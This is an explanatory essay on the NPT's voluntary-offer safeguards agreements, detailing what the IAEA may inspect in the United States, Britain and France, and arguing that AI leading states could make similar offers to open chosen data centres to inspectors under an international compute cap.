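# Voluntary-offer nuclear safeguards as a model for inspecting AI leaders

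## The nuclear treaty, its unequal inspections and the idea of an AI compute cap

Voluntary-offer safeguards are international inspections of civil nuclear plants in the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which have no duty to accept them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows these five countries to keep their nuclear weapons. Every other party has given up the right to such weapons and must open all its civil nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked inspection body. Each of the five has instead offered the IAEA a list of plants that the agency can choose to inspect.

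An international limit on the computing power behind advanced AI would face a similar problem. The companies that build the most capable systems are in the United States and China. If inspectors enforced a limit everywhere except in those two countries, other governments would have good reason to compare it to the NPT.

### Two classes of state

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Its text, reproduced in the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that definition, from the United States, which first exploded a device in 1945, to China, which did so in 1964. Because the date is fixed, no other country can ever qualify. India tested a device in 1974 and remains outside the treaty, as do Pakistan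 and Israel. In 2022 the treaty had 191 parties, 186 of them non-nuclear-weapon states, according to Liou's IAEA article *Legally bound*.

The treaty's promises differ by class of state. Article I commits the five not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them, while Article II commits the others not to receive, make or acquire them. Articles IV and VI apply to all parties. Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits them to exchanging equipment and know-how. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Most states therefore forgo the bomb in return for civil technology and a pledge that the states with bombs will work toward giving them up, an exchange usually called the NPT bargain.

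Article III requires inspections on only one side of that bargain. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or anywhere under its control. The requirement is one-sided because the safeguards' stated aim is to verify that a state is keeping its promise not to divert nuclear energy to weapons, and the five nuclear-weapon states made no such promise. France would not violate Article I by moving plutonium from a power program to a warhead program, so an inspector at a French reactor would have no NPT obligation of France's own to check.

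This legal reasoning holds up well enough, but it is less persuasive to the owner of a power station. A Japanese reactor must receive inspectors, while the NPT imposes no such duty on an American commercial reactor of the same design. Several industrial countries made this complaint during the treaty negotiations in 1967, and the voluntary offers came out of that dispute. The treaty also has no equivalent check on disarmament, the promise that matters most to the states without nuclear weapons. Article VI sets no deadline for it, and no inspector measures progress toward it.

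The inequality is also hard to undo. Any amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, though a dissatisfied state can leave on three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events".

One inspection rule binds states both with and without nuclear weapons. No party may supply nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. Suppliers thus help enforce a regime that mostly applies to their customers, and proposals for AI chips have a similar feature.

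### What an inspector does

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that a state's nuclear material is where the state says it is and has not gone into weapons. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens the core of this work to a bank audit. An inspector compares a plant's records with the reports the state has sent to the IAEA, then checks that the material is physically there by counting items, weighing them, measuring their radiation or taking samples for a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything. The IAEA's *A day in the life of a nuclear safeguards inspector* describes inspectors standing on a bridge above a pond of spent reactor fuel and identifying the fuel assemblies one by one through a special camera.

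Nuclear inspections are manageable because the material can be measured in kilograms. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much unirradiated material within a month. The IAEA had approximately 270 inspectors, according to a department booklet from around 2020.

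Until the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on what states had declared. Iraq exploited this by building a secret weapons program away from the declared sites, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group. Since then the IAEA has tried to establish that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. It has the authority to check both under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the compulsory kind, but under a voluntary offer the state decides which plants to list.

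### Compute, and three ways to cap it

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through specialized chips. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes, which is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run.

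Belfield (2024), in the University of Cambridge paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that training took 2 × 10²¹ operations for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as many. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of H100-class Nvidia chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about the demand of a city of a million people.

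A project on that scale is hard to hide because it needs halls full of chips, cooling, and a power connection that would be visible to satellites, utilities and neighbors. The chips are also traceable, since few companies can make them. Belfield estimates that many steps in the supply chain have between one and three firms, compared with 6 to 59 makers for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment. Belfield also estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and each one ships in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, as proponents of a pause in AI training point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

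The comparison with uranium is weak in one respect, however. Detectors can identify plutonium, but a visitor to a data centre can't see whether a chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The Mint article accepts that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. It argues that going well beyond a current leading model such as OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that an evader would have to disguise their use as something else, such as inference, for all that time. Belfield adds that the case for governing AI through compute gets much weaker if better algorithms cut the compute that a dangerous model needs, or if developers learn to spread training over many distant sites.

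A compute cap is an agreed limit on this capacity, and it could take three forms.

The first form is a ceiling on any single training run, say 10²⁶ operations. It comes closest to addressing the worry behind a cap, because governments use training compute as a rough measure of how capable and risky a model will be. It also depends most on records, since an inspector would need evidence of what the chips had computed and whether two declared runs were really one.

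A ceiling on each data center would limit the number of chips, or their combined speed, at one site. An inspector could count the chips, but a site under the cap could still do a large computation by running for longer. Suppose one chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly an H100's peak speed. At full speed, a site with 100,000 chips could then reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days, and a site capped at 10,000 could do so in just under four months. Real chips run below their peak, so both would take longer in practice, but the ratio would stay the same. Two or more sites that are each within the limit might also work on one model together.

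The third form is a national total covering all the advanced chips in a country. It would constrain a government's whole program, but it works only if inspectors know about every significant site, which is the completeness problem that Iraq exposed. Negotiators would also have to set a limit for each country. They could give every country the same limit, set limits by population, or start from what each country already has, and the last option would write the current lead of the United States and China into the treaty.

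None of these is the same as the compute thresholds already in regulation. According to Belfield, 10²⁶ operations had become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny of a model by 2024. A developer above such a threshold has to report and test, whereas a cap would forbid going above it.

No international compute cap is in force as of early December 2026, and the two AI leaders, the United States and China, are not publicly negotiating one. The San Francisco Declaration of November, which the United States signed, is meant to protect AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains, as The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reported; it does not limit them. The voluntary "Paris call" of the same month commits its signatories to some independent testing and early warnings, but neither the American nor the Chinese government had signed it when BetaKit's *Government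 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China has sounded more open to oversight within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) noted in September, but that is some way from accepting a compute cap.

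### The objection to unequal rules

The discrimination objection is that a regime binds or burdens some states while exempting those that wrote its rules. Belfield expects this objection to his proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", under which the countries that make advanced chips would withhold them from any state without an approved system for regulating AI. He concedes that critics could attack the agreement, like the NPT, as an "unfair divide" between states that may and may not possess a dangerous capability, and that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it.

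They might point to a recent American rule. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, CNA reports. The rule also covers certain data centers abroad that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Some of these data centers must get permission from Washington by February 17, 2027 to continue, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI). The rule is an export control aimed at China, not a cap. For a government in Jakarta or Brasília, though, it still means that one supplier state decides who gets compute, on terms that favor its own firms.

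Such a government could make the following argument against a compute cap. The AI leaders trained their strongest models before any limit existed, and would want the cap set at or above the level they had already reached. Latecomers would then have to stop at a point that the leaders had passed or were free to approach, much as the NPT's 1967 cutoff date closed the list of nuclear-weapon states at five. Foreign inspectors would visit data centers in Indonesia and Brazil but not those in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. If the leaders also held a veto over amendments, as those five states do in the NPT, no other country could correct the terms without their consent.

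Belfield argues that his proposal should be compared with existing export controls, which simply shut some countries out, whereas an agreement would at least show them how to regain access. That is a reasonable point about chips, but it does little to answer a state that objects to having its access controlled at all. A cap could also be less unequal than the NPT if the leaders accepted the same limit as everyone else.

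The nuclear precedent fits AI inspections less well than it first appears. The NPT exists to stop new countries from getting the bomb, so exempting the five that already had it from inspection was at least consistent with its purpose. A compute cap would exist to hold back the largest training runs, which take place mainly in the United States and China or on behalf of their companies. Exempting those two countries from inspection would leave unchecked the activity the cap was meant to limit.

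The objection contains two complaints, one about who may have the capability and the other about who must let inspectors in. The nuclear-weapon states never gave way on the first, but they made a partial concession on the second by opening some civil plants that they selected themselves. Under a compute cap, the United States and China could make a similar concession by opening some data centers of their own choosing to international inspectors. Would that answer the objection?

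## What the US, British and French agreements let the IAEA inspect

The United States made its offer binding in a treaty with the IAEA, signed in Vienna in November 1977. The treaty came into force on December 9, 1980, after the Senate consented unanimously. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation has published the text, with a history of its use up to the mid-1990s, as *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

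Under its treaty with the IAEA, the United States decides which facilities are eligible for inspection, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. The British and French agreements divide the decision the same way, but the three countries differ in which facilities they list as eligible and how freely they can remove them.

### Who chooses the sites

Under Article 1(a) of the US agreement, the IAEA may apply safeguards to the nuclear material in every US facility except those "associated with activities with direct national security significance". Article 1(b) required the United States to give the IAEA a list of the facilities without any such association when the agreement came into force, and the United States may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate".

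The treaty has a long article of definitions but does not define "direct national security significance", so American officials interpret the phrase themselves. In practice, a facility is eligible once the US government has reviewed it and cleared it for the list. The first list, which the US sent to the IAEA in December 1980, contained more than 200 facilities. Some were commercial plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civil nuclear power, and others belonged to the Department of Energy.

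Article 2(b) gives the IAEA the right to identify, "from time to time", the facilities on the current list where it wants to apply safeguards. It can add facilities later and drop those it no longer wants to inspect. Washington has no right to substitute another plant for one the IAEA has picked, though it can take that plant off the list.

The IAEA's choice is not completely free, however. Under Article 2(c), it must proceed in a way that both sides agree takes account of a US duty not to discriminate between American "commercial firms similarly situated". Inspecting one fuel manufacturer every year and never its rival, for example, would burden only the first company. Because the United States must agree to the approach, it has some influence over the pattern of inspections. It can also ask for consultations under Article 80 if it thinks the inspectors are concentrating too much on particular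 facilities.

The IAEA also accepted some criteria of its own. When its Board of Governors approved the agreement in 1976, the Director General told the Board that the agency would look for facilities that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition, which were the ones foreign competitors cared about most.

Descriptions of voluntary offers often leave out this division of roles. *BREXATOM* (2019), a paper on Britain's departure from the European nuclear community Euratom, describes the agreements as limited to facilities "which the State allows to be inspected". That accurately describes the list, but a reader could easily and mistakenly conclude that the state also picks the sites that inspectors visit. A government that wanted to show the IAEA only its best-run reactor would have to leave every other reactor off the list. At least in the American case, other governments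 could see that it had done so, because the NRC publishes its part of the list.

The United States can keep the IAEA from choosing a facility by leaving it off the list, and the treaty gives the agency no procedure for arguing that the facility should have been included. The IAEA can ask for consultations on how to interpret the agreement, and an arbitral tribunal can settle some disputes, but the words "as it deems appropriate" give an arbitrator little basis for overruling a US decision about the list.

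### Inside a selected facility

Article 3(c) requires the IAEA to use the same procedures in an American plant as it uses in a similar plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The United States made its offer to show other countries that inspection would not put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. Lighter inspection of American plants would have defeated that purpose, even if the IAEA had chosen the plants freely.

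The NRC's *International Safeguards*, a guide for American operators last updated in June 2012, describes what happens after the IAEA selects a plant. The NRC notifies the operator, and the operator, the NRC and the IAEA then meet several times to work out the details. The operator fills in a questionnaire about the plant and how nuclear material moves through it. After the negotiations, the IAEA draws up a "facility attachment", which sets out how inspection will work at that plant.

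Under the treaty, both sides should try to finish these arrangements within ninety days, but the first ones took about a year. The IAEA made its first selections early in 1981, and the first facility attachments came into force in early 1982. The treaty allows ad hoc inspections in the meantime.

During routine inspections, IAEA inspectors may examine the accounting records but may go only to certain "strategic points", places where measurements, seals or cameras provide the information they need. The IAEA normally gives a week's notice for a power reactor and at least 24 hours for a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent. It may also carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

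The United States can object to an individual inspector, and the IAEA must then propose another. If repeated refusals begin to obstruct inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. American officials may accompany the inspectors as long as this does not delay the inspectors.

Several clauses protect secrets. If the United States regards design information as particularly sensitive, IAEA staff can examine it on American premises without taking it away. The IAEA can draw an accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step in a process, so that inspectors can account for what enters and leaves it. According to the NRC's guide, the US government may arrange for sensitive equipment or activities to be concealed during a visit, but the operator must then make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data in another way. The IAEA must not pass what it learns to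 other states or companies.

Most of these protections also appear in the British and French agreements. Article 3(c) ties the American procedures to those that apply to non-nuclear-weapon states, so the protections are a weak reason to call the offers a sham.

The treaty also limits how much inspection each plant can receive. A power reactor can receive at most one-sixth of a man-year of routine inspection a year, or 50 man-days. A man-day is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours in a day.

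For a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel, the inspection ceiling is one-third of a man-year (100 man-days) plus 0.4 × E man-days. E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, E is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. If a plant processes 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year at 4 percent enrichment, E is 1,000,000 × 0.04², or 1,600, and the ceiling is 100 + 640, or 740 man-days a year.

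The British agreement uses the same scheme. For plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the ceiling is 30 × √E person-days a year, and never below 450. A plant working with 900 kilograms of plutonium could receive up to 900 person-days of inspection a year, while the same plutonium in a sealed store could receive no more than 50. All three agreements also require the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed.

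Under the American treaty, the United States and the IAEA each pay their own costs, so the IAEA's budget covers inspections of the plants that the United States offers. The IAEA also pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request, and it reimburses a plant's extraordinary expenses if it agreed to them beforehand.

### What the inspections verify

The American agreement has a narrower aim than the compulsory ones. Under Article 28, the aim is the timely detection of a withdrawal of nuclear material "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and those terms allow the United States to withdraw material.

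If the US government wanted to use the plutonium in a safeguarded reactor's spent fuel for warheads, it could withdraw the fuel without breaking the agreement by notifying the IAEA in advance under Article 12. Safeguards on the fuel would end at the moment of withdrawal. Removing the fuel without notice would be a breach.

An inspector in an American plant checks whether the plant's accounts are accurate and whether material has left it without notice. The agreement does not limit the number of American weapons or the production of material for them. The State Department's history lists the absence of any limit on how the United States uses nuclear material as one of the basic differences between this agreement and the compulsory ones.

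The United States can also remove a whole facility under Article 34. If the IAEA has selected the facility, the government has to name it in advance, give the removal date and state the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside. In "exceptional circumstances" it can skip the advance notice. Neither Article 1(b) nor Article 34 requires the government to give a reason, though the State Department's history describes removal as a step for facilities that become associated with national security work.

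The duty to notify still has some value. The IAEA would know how much material had left its view and what kind it was, and an unexplained loss would still be a violation. If the Board found that the United States had not complied, it could call on the United States to correct this, and make a formal report under the IAEA's statute if that did not happen within a reasonable time. The agreement lasts as long as the United States remains in the NPT. Either side can end it earlier with six months' notice, but only after they have tried and failed to agree on changes that would keep it serving its original purpose.

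### Reporting without routine inspection

Under a protocol to the American agreement, the IAEA can require reports from as many as it chooses of the eligible facilities it has not selected for full inspection. Australia and several other countries had wanted every eligible facility to at least submit reports, but the IAEA worried that these would overwhelm its staff, so the protocol left the number to the agency.

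A facility in the reporting tier gives the IAEA its design information, and the United States reports on the facility's nuclear material. The first report covers all the nuclear material in the plant. After that, the United States must report each month's changes within thirty days of the end of the month, and a full balance within thirty days of each physical stocktaking. The plant must keep its records for at least five years. With a week's notice, the IAEA can send inspectors to check that the building matches its design information.

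The IAEA does not carry out routine inspections at these plants. Its staff can check the plants' reports against one another, for example by comparing a shipment one plant reports with the receipt another reports, but they cannot count the fuel assemblies or take samples to find out whether the reports are true. They would probably not detect a false set of accounts that was internally consistent.

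The tier prepares a plant for full inspection. If the IAEA later selects the plant, the design information and reporting arrangements are already in place, and the protocol carries them over as far as they fit. The IAEA can also move a plant from full inspection to this tier, in which case the operator keeps reporting after inspectors stop visiting.

### The British and French offers

Britain was the first nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement of this kind, signing with the IAEA and Euratom in September 1976. The agreement came into force on August 14, 1978. Britain has since replaced it with the one in the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), which is now in force. The French agreement, also with Euratom, is in the IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981). The main terms of the British and French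 agreements compare with the American ones as follows.

| | United States | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | December 9, 1980 | August 14, 1978; new agreement from December 31, 2020 | September 12, 1981 |
| Material on offer | All, except in facilities associated with activities of direct national security significance | All in civil use, except for national security exclusions | Whatever France designates |
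| Reason needed to remove a facility | None stated | National security | None stated |
| Notice of removal | In advance for selected facilities, except in exceptional circumstances | In advance | In advance |
| Who selects facilities for routine inspection | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA |
| Eligible facilities outside routine inspection | Report if the IAEA chooses them for the protocol | All report | All report |

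The British wording is the tightest of the three. Britain accepts safeguards on nuclear material in its facilities "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only", and the same limit applies when it deletes a facility from the list or withdraws material. Britain still decides what national security requires, so the difference may matter little in a serious dispute. But taking a plant off the list merely because the inspections were expensive or annoying would go against the British text, though not the American one.

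British reporting is also broader. Facilities that the IAEA has not selected must still supply all the information needed for safeguards, so the lighter tier applies automatically. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on offer, according to ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*. Inspectors can also visit any listed facility to check its first report or design information, even if the IAEA has not selected it for routine inspection.

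The exclusion can apply to part of a site. Both the British and the French texts refer to "facilities or parts thereof", so a government can list one building or one section of a plant and leave the rest out.

In a written answer to Parliament in March 1983, the energy minister John Moore said that Britain's agreement with the IAEA was "not intended to provide an assurance to other Governments" that civil material would stay out of defense use, and he pointed to the clause that allows withdrawals (Hansard, 1983). He added that Britain had never withdrawn plutonium from the power stations of the two state electricity boards, and that it could not withdraw any material for which a supplier country had imposed a civil-use condition. For that material, the supplier's contract restricted Britain more than the IAEA agreement did.

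The 1978 agreement was between Britain, the IAEA and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, so Britain had to replace it when it left Euratom. Euratom runs its own system of nuclear accounts and inspections in its member states, and that system had covered all British civil nuclear installations since January 1973. Britain and the IAEA signed a new two-party agreement on June 7, 2018. It took effect at 23:00 GMT on December 31, 2020, the moment the old one ended.

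The scope of Britain's offer stayed the same after it left Euratom. The UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017) quotes the first article of the old agreement, which has the same phrase about exclusions for national security reasons only. The IAEA used to check the findings of a regional inspectorate, and it now checks Britain's own national accounting system. Britain still accepts IAEA inspections voluntarily, but until 2020 its civil plants were also under a European safeguards system that it had joined by treaty.

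The French offer is narrower. France accepts safeguards on material "that it will have designated" (a literal translation of the first article), but doesn't promise to designate all its civil material. It may remove anything from the list, or withdraw material from the agreement, at any time with notice. Neither clause requires it to cite national security or any other reason. Once a plant is on the list, though, the IAEA can select it for routine inspection, as in Britain, and listed plants that aren't selected still have to report.

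The Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord entre la France* (October 1980) sets out the French government's motives for the agreement. Some exporters of nuclear material demanded, on principle, the same safeguards from all their customers, including those with nuclear weapons. France had already made such commitments and expected to make more, and the agreement gave the IAEA a legal basis for checking them on French soil. The government assured senators that the agreement would not obstruct the military programs, which could use material free of such conditions, and that France alone would decide whether to import material under IAEA control.

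This makes the French agreement look more like an arrangement for imports than an answer to countries that complained about unequal inspection. Its preamble mentions encouraging more states to accept safeguards, but not the NPT, which France joined only in 1992. One clause fits the import purpose. If safeguarded material is processed with other material, safeguards cover the whole mixture until the two are separated, and the agreement then divides the losses and products in proportion to what went in.

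Euratom also inspected French civil plants. The French government described Euratom's task as ensuring, through inspections and penalties, that civil nuclear material was used only as declared. France's voluntary offer to the IAEA was weak, so IAEA inspectors had fewer rights at these plants than Euratom inspectors did.

Russia and China also have voluntary-offer agreements in force, according to ONR. It describes the five agreements together as covering "some or all" of the states' peaceful nuclear activities, which could describe either the broad British offer or a much shorter list.

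### The additional protocols

After Iraq's secret program was discovered in 1991, the IAEA sought wider legal powers. In 1997 its Board approved a model for an additional protocol, an agreement under which a state declares more of its nuclear activities and gives inspectors wider access. The United States, Britain and France each have one.

The United States signed its protocol in June 1998. The Senate consented in March 2004, Congress passed the necessary law in 2006, and the protocol took effect on January 6, 2009. According to the NRC's guide, it follows the model word for word, except that it adds the same exclusion for activities of direct national security significance.

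The protocol extends reporting beyond reactors and fuel plants. American companies and agencies must also report research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the manufacture of certain nuclear equipment, uranium and thorium mining, and exports and imports of specialized equipment. The government compiles the reports and sends them to the IAEA. If the IAEA has a question about them, it can ask for "complementary access", a visit at short notice to check whether the information is correct and complete. American officials accompany the inspectors to protect classified and commercial information.

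This comes closer than any other American arrangement to checking completeness. An inspector can ask whether a declared company has left something out of its report, but has no right to enter a facility that the United States has excluded on national-security grounds.

Britain's additional protocol and the new agreement both came into force on December 31, 2020, according to a later treaty between Britain and Euratom reproduced by Lexaris. The protocol gives the IAEA broader rights of access to information and locations than the voluntary offer does, according to the UK government's *Civil nuclear safeguards*. France also has an additional protocol, whose text the IAEA circulated in February 2005, as its *The Text of the Agreement of 27 July 1978 Between France* shows.

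### What the IAEA has inspected in the United States since 1981

In early 1981 the IAEA selected two commercial reactors and one commercial fuel plant from the list of more than 200 facilities. In August it added a decommissioned government research reactor where the United States was storing some plutonium. This settled an older obligation to place two kilograms of plutonium under safeguards. In early 1982 the IAEA put two more fuel plants in the reporting tier.

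From then until 1988 the IAEA rotated its inspections, selecting a different fuel plant and two different reactors about every two years and releasing the previous ones. By the end of 1984 every commercial American plant that made fuel for power reactors had been through full selection or the reporting tier. The rotation spread the burden among competing companies, as Article 2(c) required, and meant that any reactor operator on the list might be selected next. It also meant that at any given time nearly all American reactors had no IAEA inspectors.

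Under the treaty's ceilings, two reactors could together receive up to 100 man-days of inspection a year. If the fuel plant was the size of the one in the earlier example, the three plants together could receive up to 840 man-days, or 2.8 man-years. These ceilings only roughly indicate the actual effort, which may have been lower.

The IAEA went furthest at the gas centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium and can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, so enrichment plants are among the most sensitive in the civil industry. The United States put Portsmouth on its list in July 1983, and the IAEA selected it the next month. Inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the cascade halls, where the centrifuges stand. The Department of Energy canceled the project in June 1985, workers removed the nuclear material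 in July, and the plant then came off the list.

Portsmouth shows that a nuclear-weapon state could let foreign inspectors make unannounced visits to one of its most sensitive civil plants. But the arrangement lasted less than two years, on a project the government then abandoned, so it is weak evidence of how the United States would have treated inspectors at a large enrichment plant in regular operation.

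In September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would place nuclear material it no longer needed for defense under IAEA safeguards. The government then did so with highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at the Hanford site in Washington State, and it planned to add plutonium at Rocky Flats in Colorado. It acted at least partly under the 1977 agreement, which lets the United States add facilities to the list as well as remove them. Inspectors gained access to material from the weapons program, although the agreement was intended for commercial plants and did not oblige the United States to offer that material.

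By June 2012, the IAEA was inspecting only one facility in the United States, according to an NRC guide from that month. This was the K Area Material Storage Vault at the Savannah River site in South Carolina, which belongs to the Department of Energy. The guide counts about 265 facilities on the list that had a license from the NRC or a state regulator. Four NRC-licensed facilities were sending accounting data. A government vault has no foreign commercial rival, so by then the inspections were doing little to address the original complaint about competition.

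The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, last reviewed in December 2020, gives the most complete totals. The United States had listed more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities since the agreement came into force. Four were reporting data at the time, the same number as in 2012. The IAEA had inspected twelve since 1980, which is fewer than one in twenty of those ever listed. The total given eight years earlier was 265, and a count of all facilities ever listed should not fall, so the two totals were probably counted differently. The proportion inspected is below one in twenty with either.

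The twelve plants in the NRC's count may all come from the 1980s rotation, which had four rounds of three plants in roughly 1981, 1983, 1985 and 1987. The NRC does not name the plants, so this inference rests only on the matching totals. If it is correct, the IAEA inspected almost no new commercial plants in the United States in the three decades after the rotation ended. The NRC's count excludes Department of Energy sites such as Portsmouth and the Savannah River vault.

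The American list is not updated automatically either. By its December 2020 review, the NRC had posted changes up to 2018, and the 2019 update was still awaiting approval. The NRC recorded no changes in 2008, 2014 or 2017.

Outsiders depend heavily on the American government for these numbers because Article 5 forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns under the agreement. The exception is summarized information on nuclear material, which the IAEA may publish if the Board decides to and the United States consents. Each year the IAEA reports to the Board its conclusion on the accuracy of the American declarations for the selected facilities. In 2012 these were one vault under inspection and four plants that sent in their accounts.

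## The case for a voluntary offer by AI leaders

The IAEA has inspected few American plants, but the United States made its offer to reassure foreign competitors, not to have its whole industry checked. Under a compute cap, an AI leader could make the same kind of offer by listing some of its data centers and letting an international agency choose which ones to inspect.

### What a leader would gain

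Suppose inspectors count the chips and read the records at a company's large data center in Brazil, but don't inspect its rival in Virginia. The Brazilian company could reasonably suspect that the rules exist to slow it down, or that its customers' secrets will end up abroad. If the same inspectors did the same in Virginia, the American company would face the same interruptions. It would also insist on strict confidentiality, because it would probably have more secrets to lose. As long as the procedures had to be the same everywhere, any protection the American company won would also cover the Brazilian one.

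The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists demonstrating compliance among the uses of verification, alongside detecting and deterring violations. A government can build confidence by showing, openly but securely, that it complies.

A leader could also act without waiting for the other. Just before the November 2026 summit, the US Treasury secretary said the two sides would discuss ways to warn each other about AI safety problems and share testing methods, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that binding, verifiable agreements between the two will take a long time. Each nuclear-weapon state signed its own agreement with the IAEA on its own timetable. Washington could likewise make an offer without Beijing's consent,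 and Beijing could match it later or go first.

The inspections would need few inspectors. If the agency inspected ten data centers in each of the two countries, with the same ceiling as for an American power reactor, 50 man-days a year per site, it would need at most 1,000 man-days a year. That is three and a third man-years, since the treaty counts 300 man-days as a man-year. Allowing for travel, training and report-writing, ten full-time inspectors is a safer guess.

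The inspectors' pay would depend on where the agency recruited them. Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Ten inspectors would therefore cost about $1 million a year at IAEA rates and at least $5 million at industry rates, before equipment and support staff. Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of the US government's main AI testing center at $15 million and that of its British counterpart at nearly $90 million.

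The companies would lose some computing time. If inspectors took 100 randomly chosen chips out of service for a day at a site with 100,000, the site would lose 0.1 percent of that day's capacity. But a training run spread across the whole site might have to pause, so timing would matter. The American nuclear agreement sensibly requires inspectors to avoid delaying a plant's operation. It also bars them from running any equipment themselves, so they must ask the operator to do it.

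Inspectors would also get practice on the newest systems, where they need it most. If they worked only outside the United States and China, they would tend to learn on smaller or older systems. The rules for chemical inspections date from 1997 and largely still work, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An agency that never saw the newest data centers would soon be using outdated methods.

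Finally, a leader can widen an offer later. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The United States later extended its own offer to surplus weapons material. A president who could not persuade Congress to open every large data center to inspection might still be able to open five.

### Proposals for starting small

Several authors have argued for limited or gradual inspection of AI, though none of them proposes a voluntary offer. Belfield puts inspections last in a five-phase plan for an International AI Agency. Government AI safety institutes would first test new models and then pool their methods and data. Governments would agree on common safeguards at international AI summits. The agency would monitor compliance, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised and later by remote cryptographic checks.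 It would then begin trial audits and inspections of data centers.

Belfield calls inspections "clearly a long-term goal" and points out that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came roughly thirteen years after the agency's founding. He would limit inspections to the largest clusters of chips and design them to protect trade secrets. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing their trade secrets. AI inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring.

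Belfield proposes access to advanced chips as the incentive for joining the agency. He thinks an agency of US allies without China is the more likely outcome, which would leave out one of the two AI leaders. A voluntary offer would not require a shared bloc or chips as an incentive, but it would give the offering state much more control over what inspectors saw.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board also recommends an incremental approach. Developers would start with self-reporting and hard-to-falsify audit trails. A system for notifying governments or an international body about new models would at first cover only large training runs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring. Inspectors would visit when the data showed something odd or a member state asked, and might also make routine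 visits to "top-tier facilities".

The policy researcher Miles Brundage supports an "IAEA for AI" with access to at least some of the world's compute. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he writes that tracking the ten largest data centers may be very feasible, but tracking the top 100 would be much harder.

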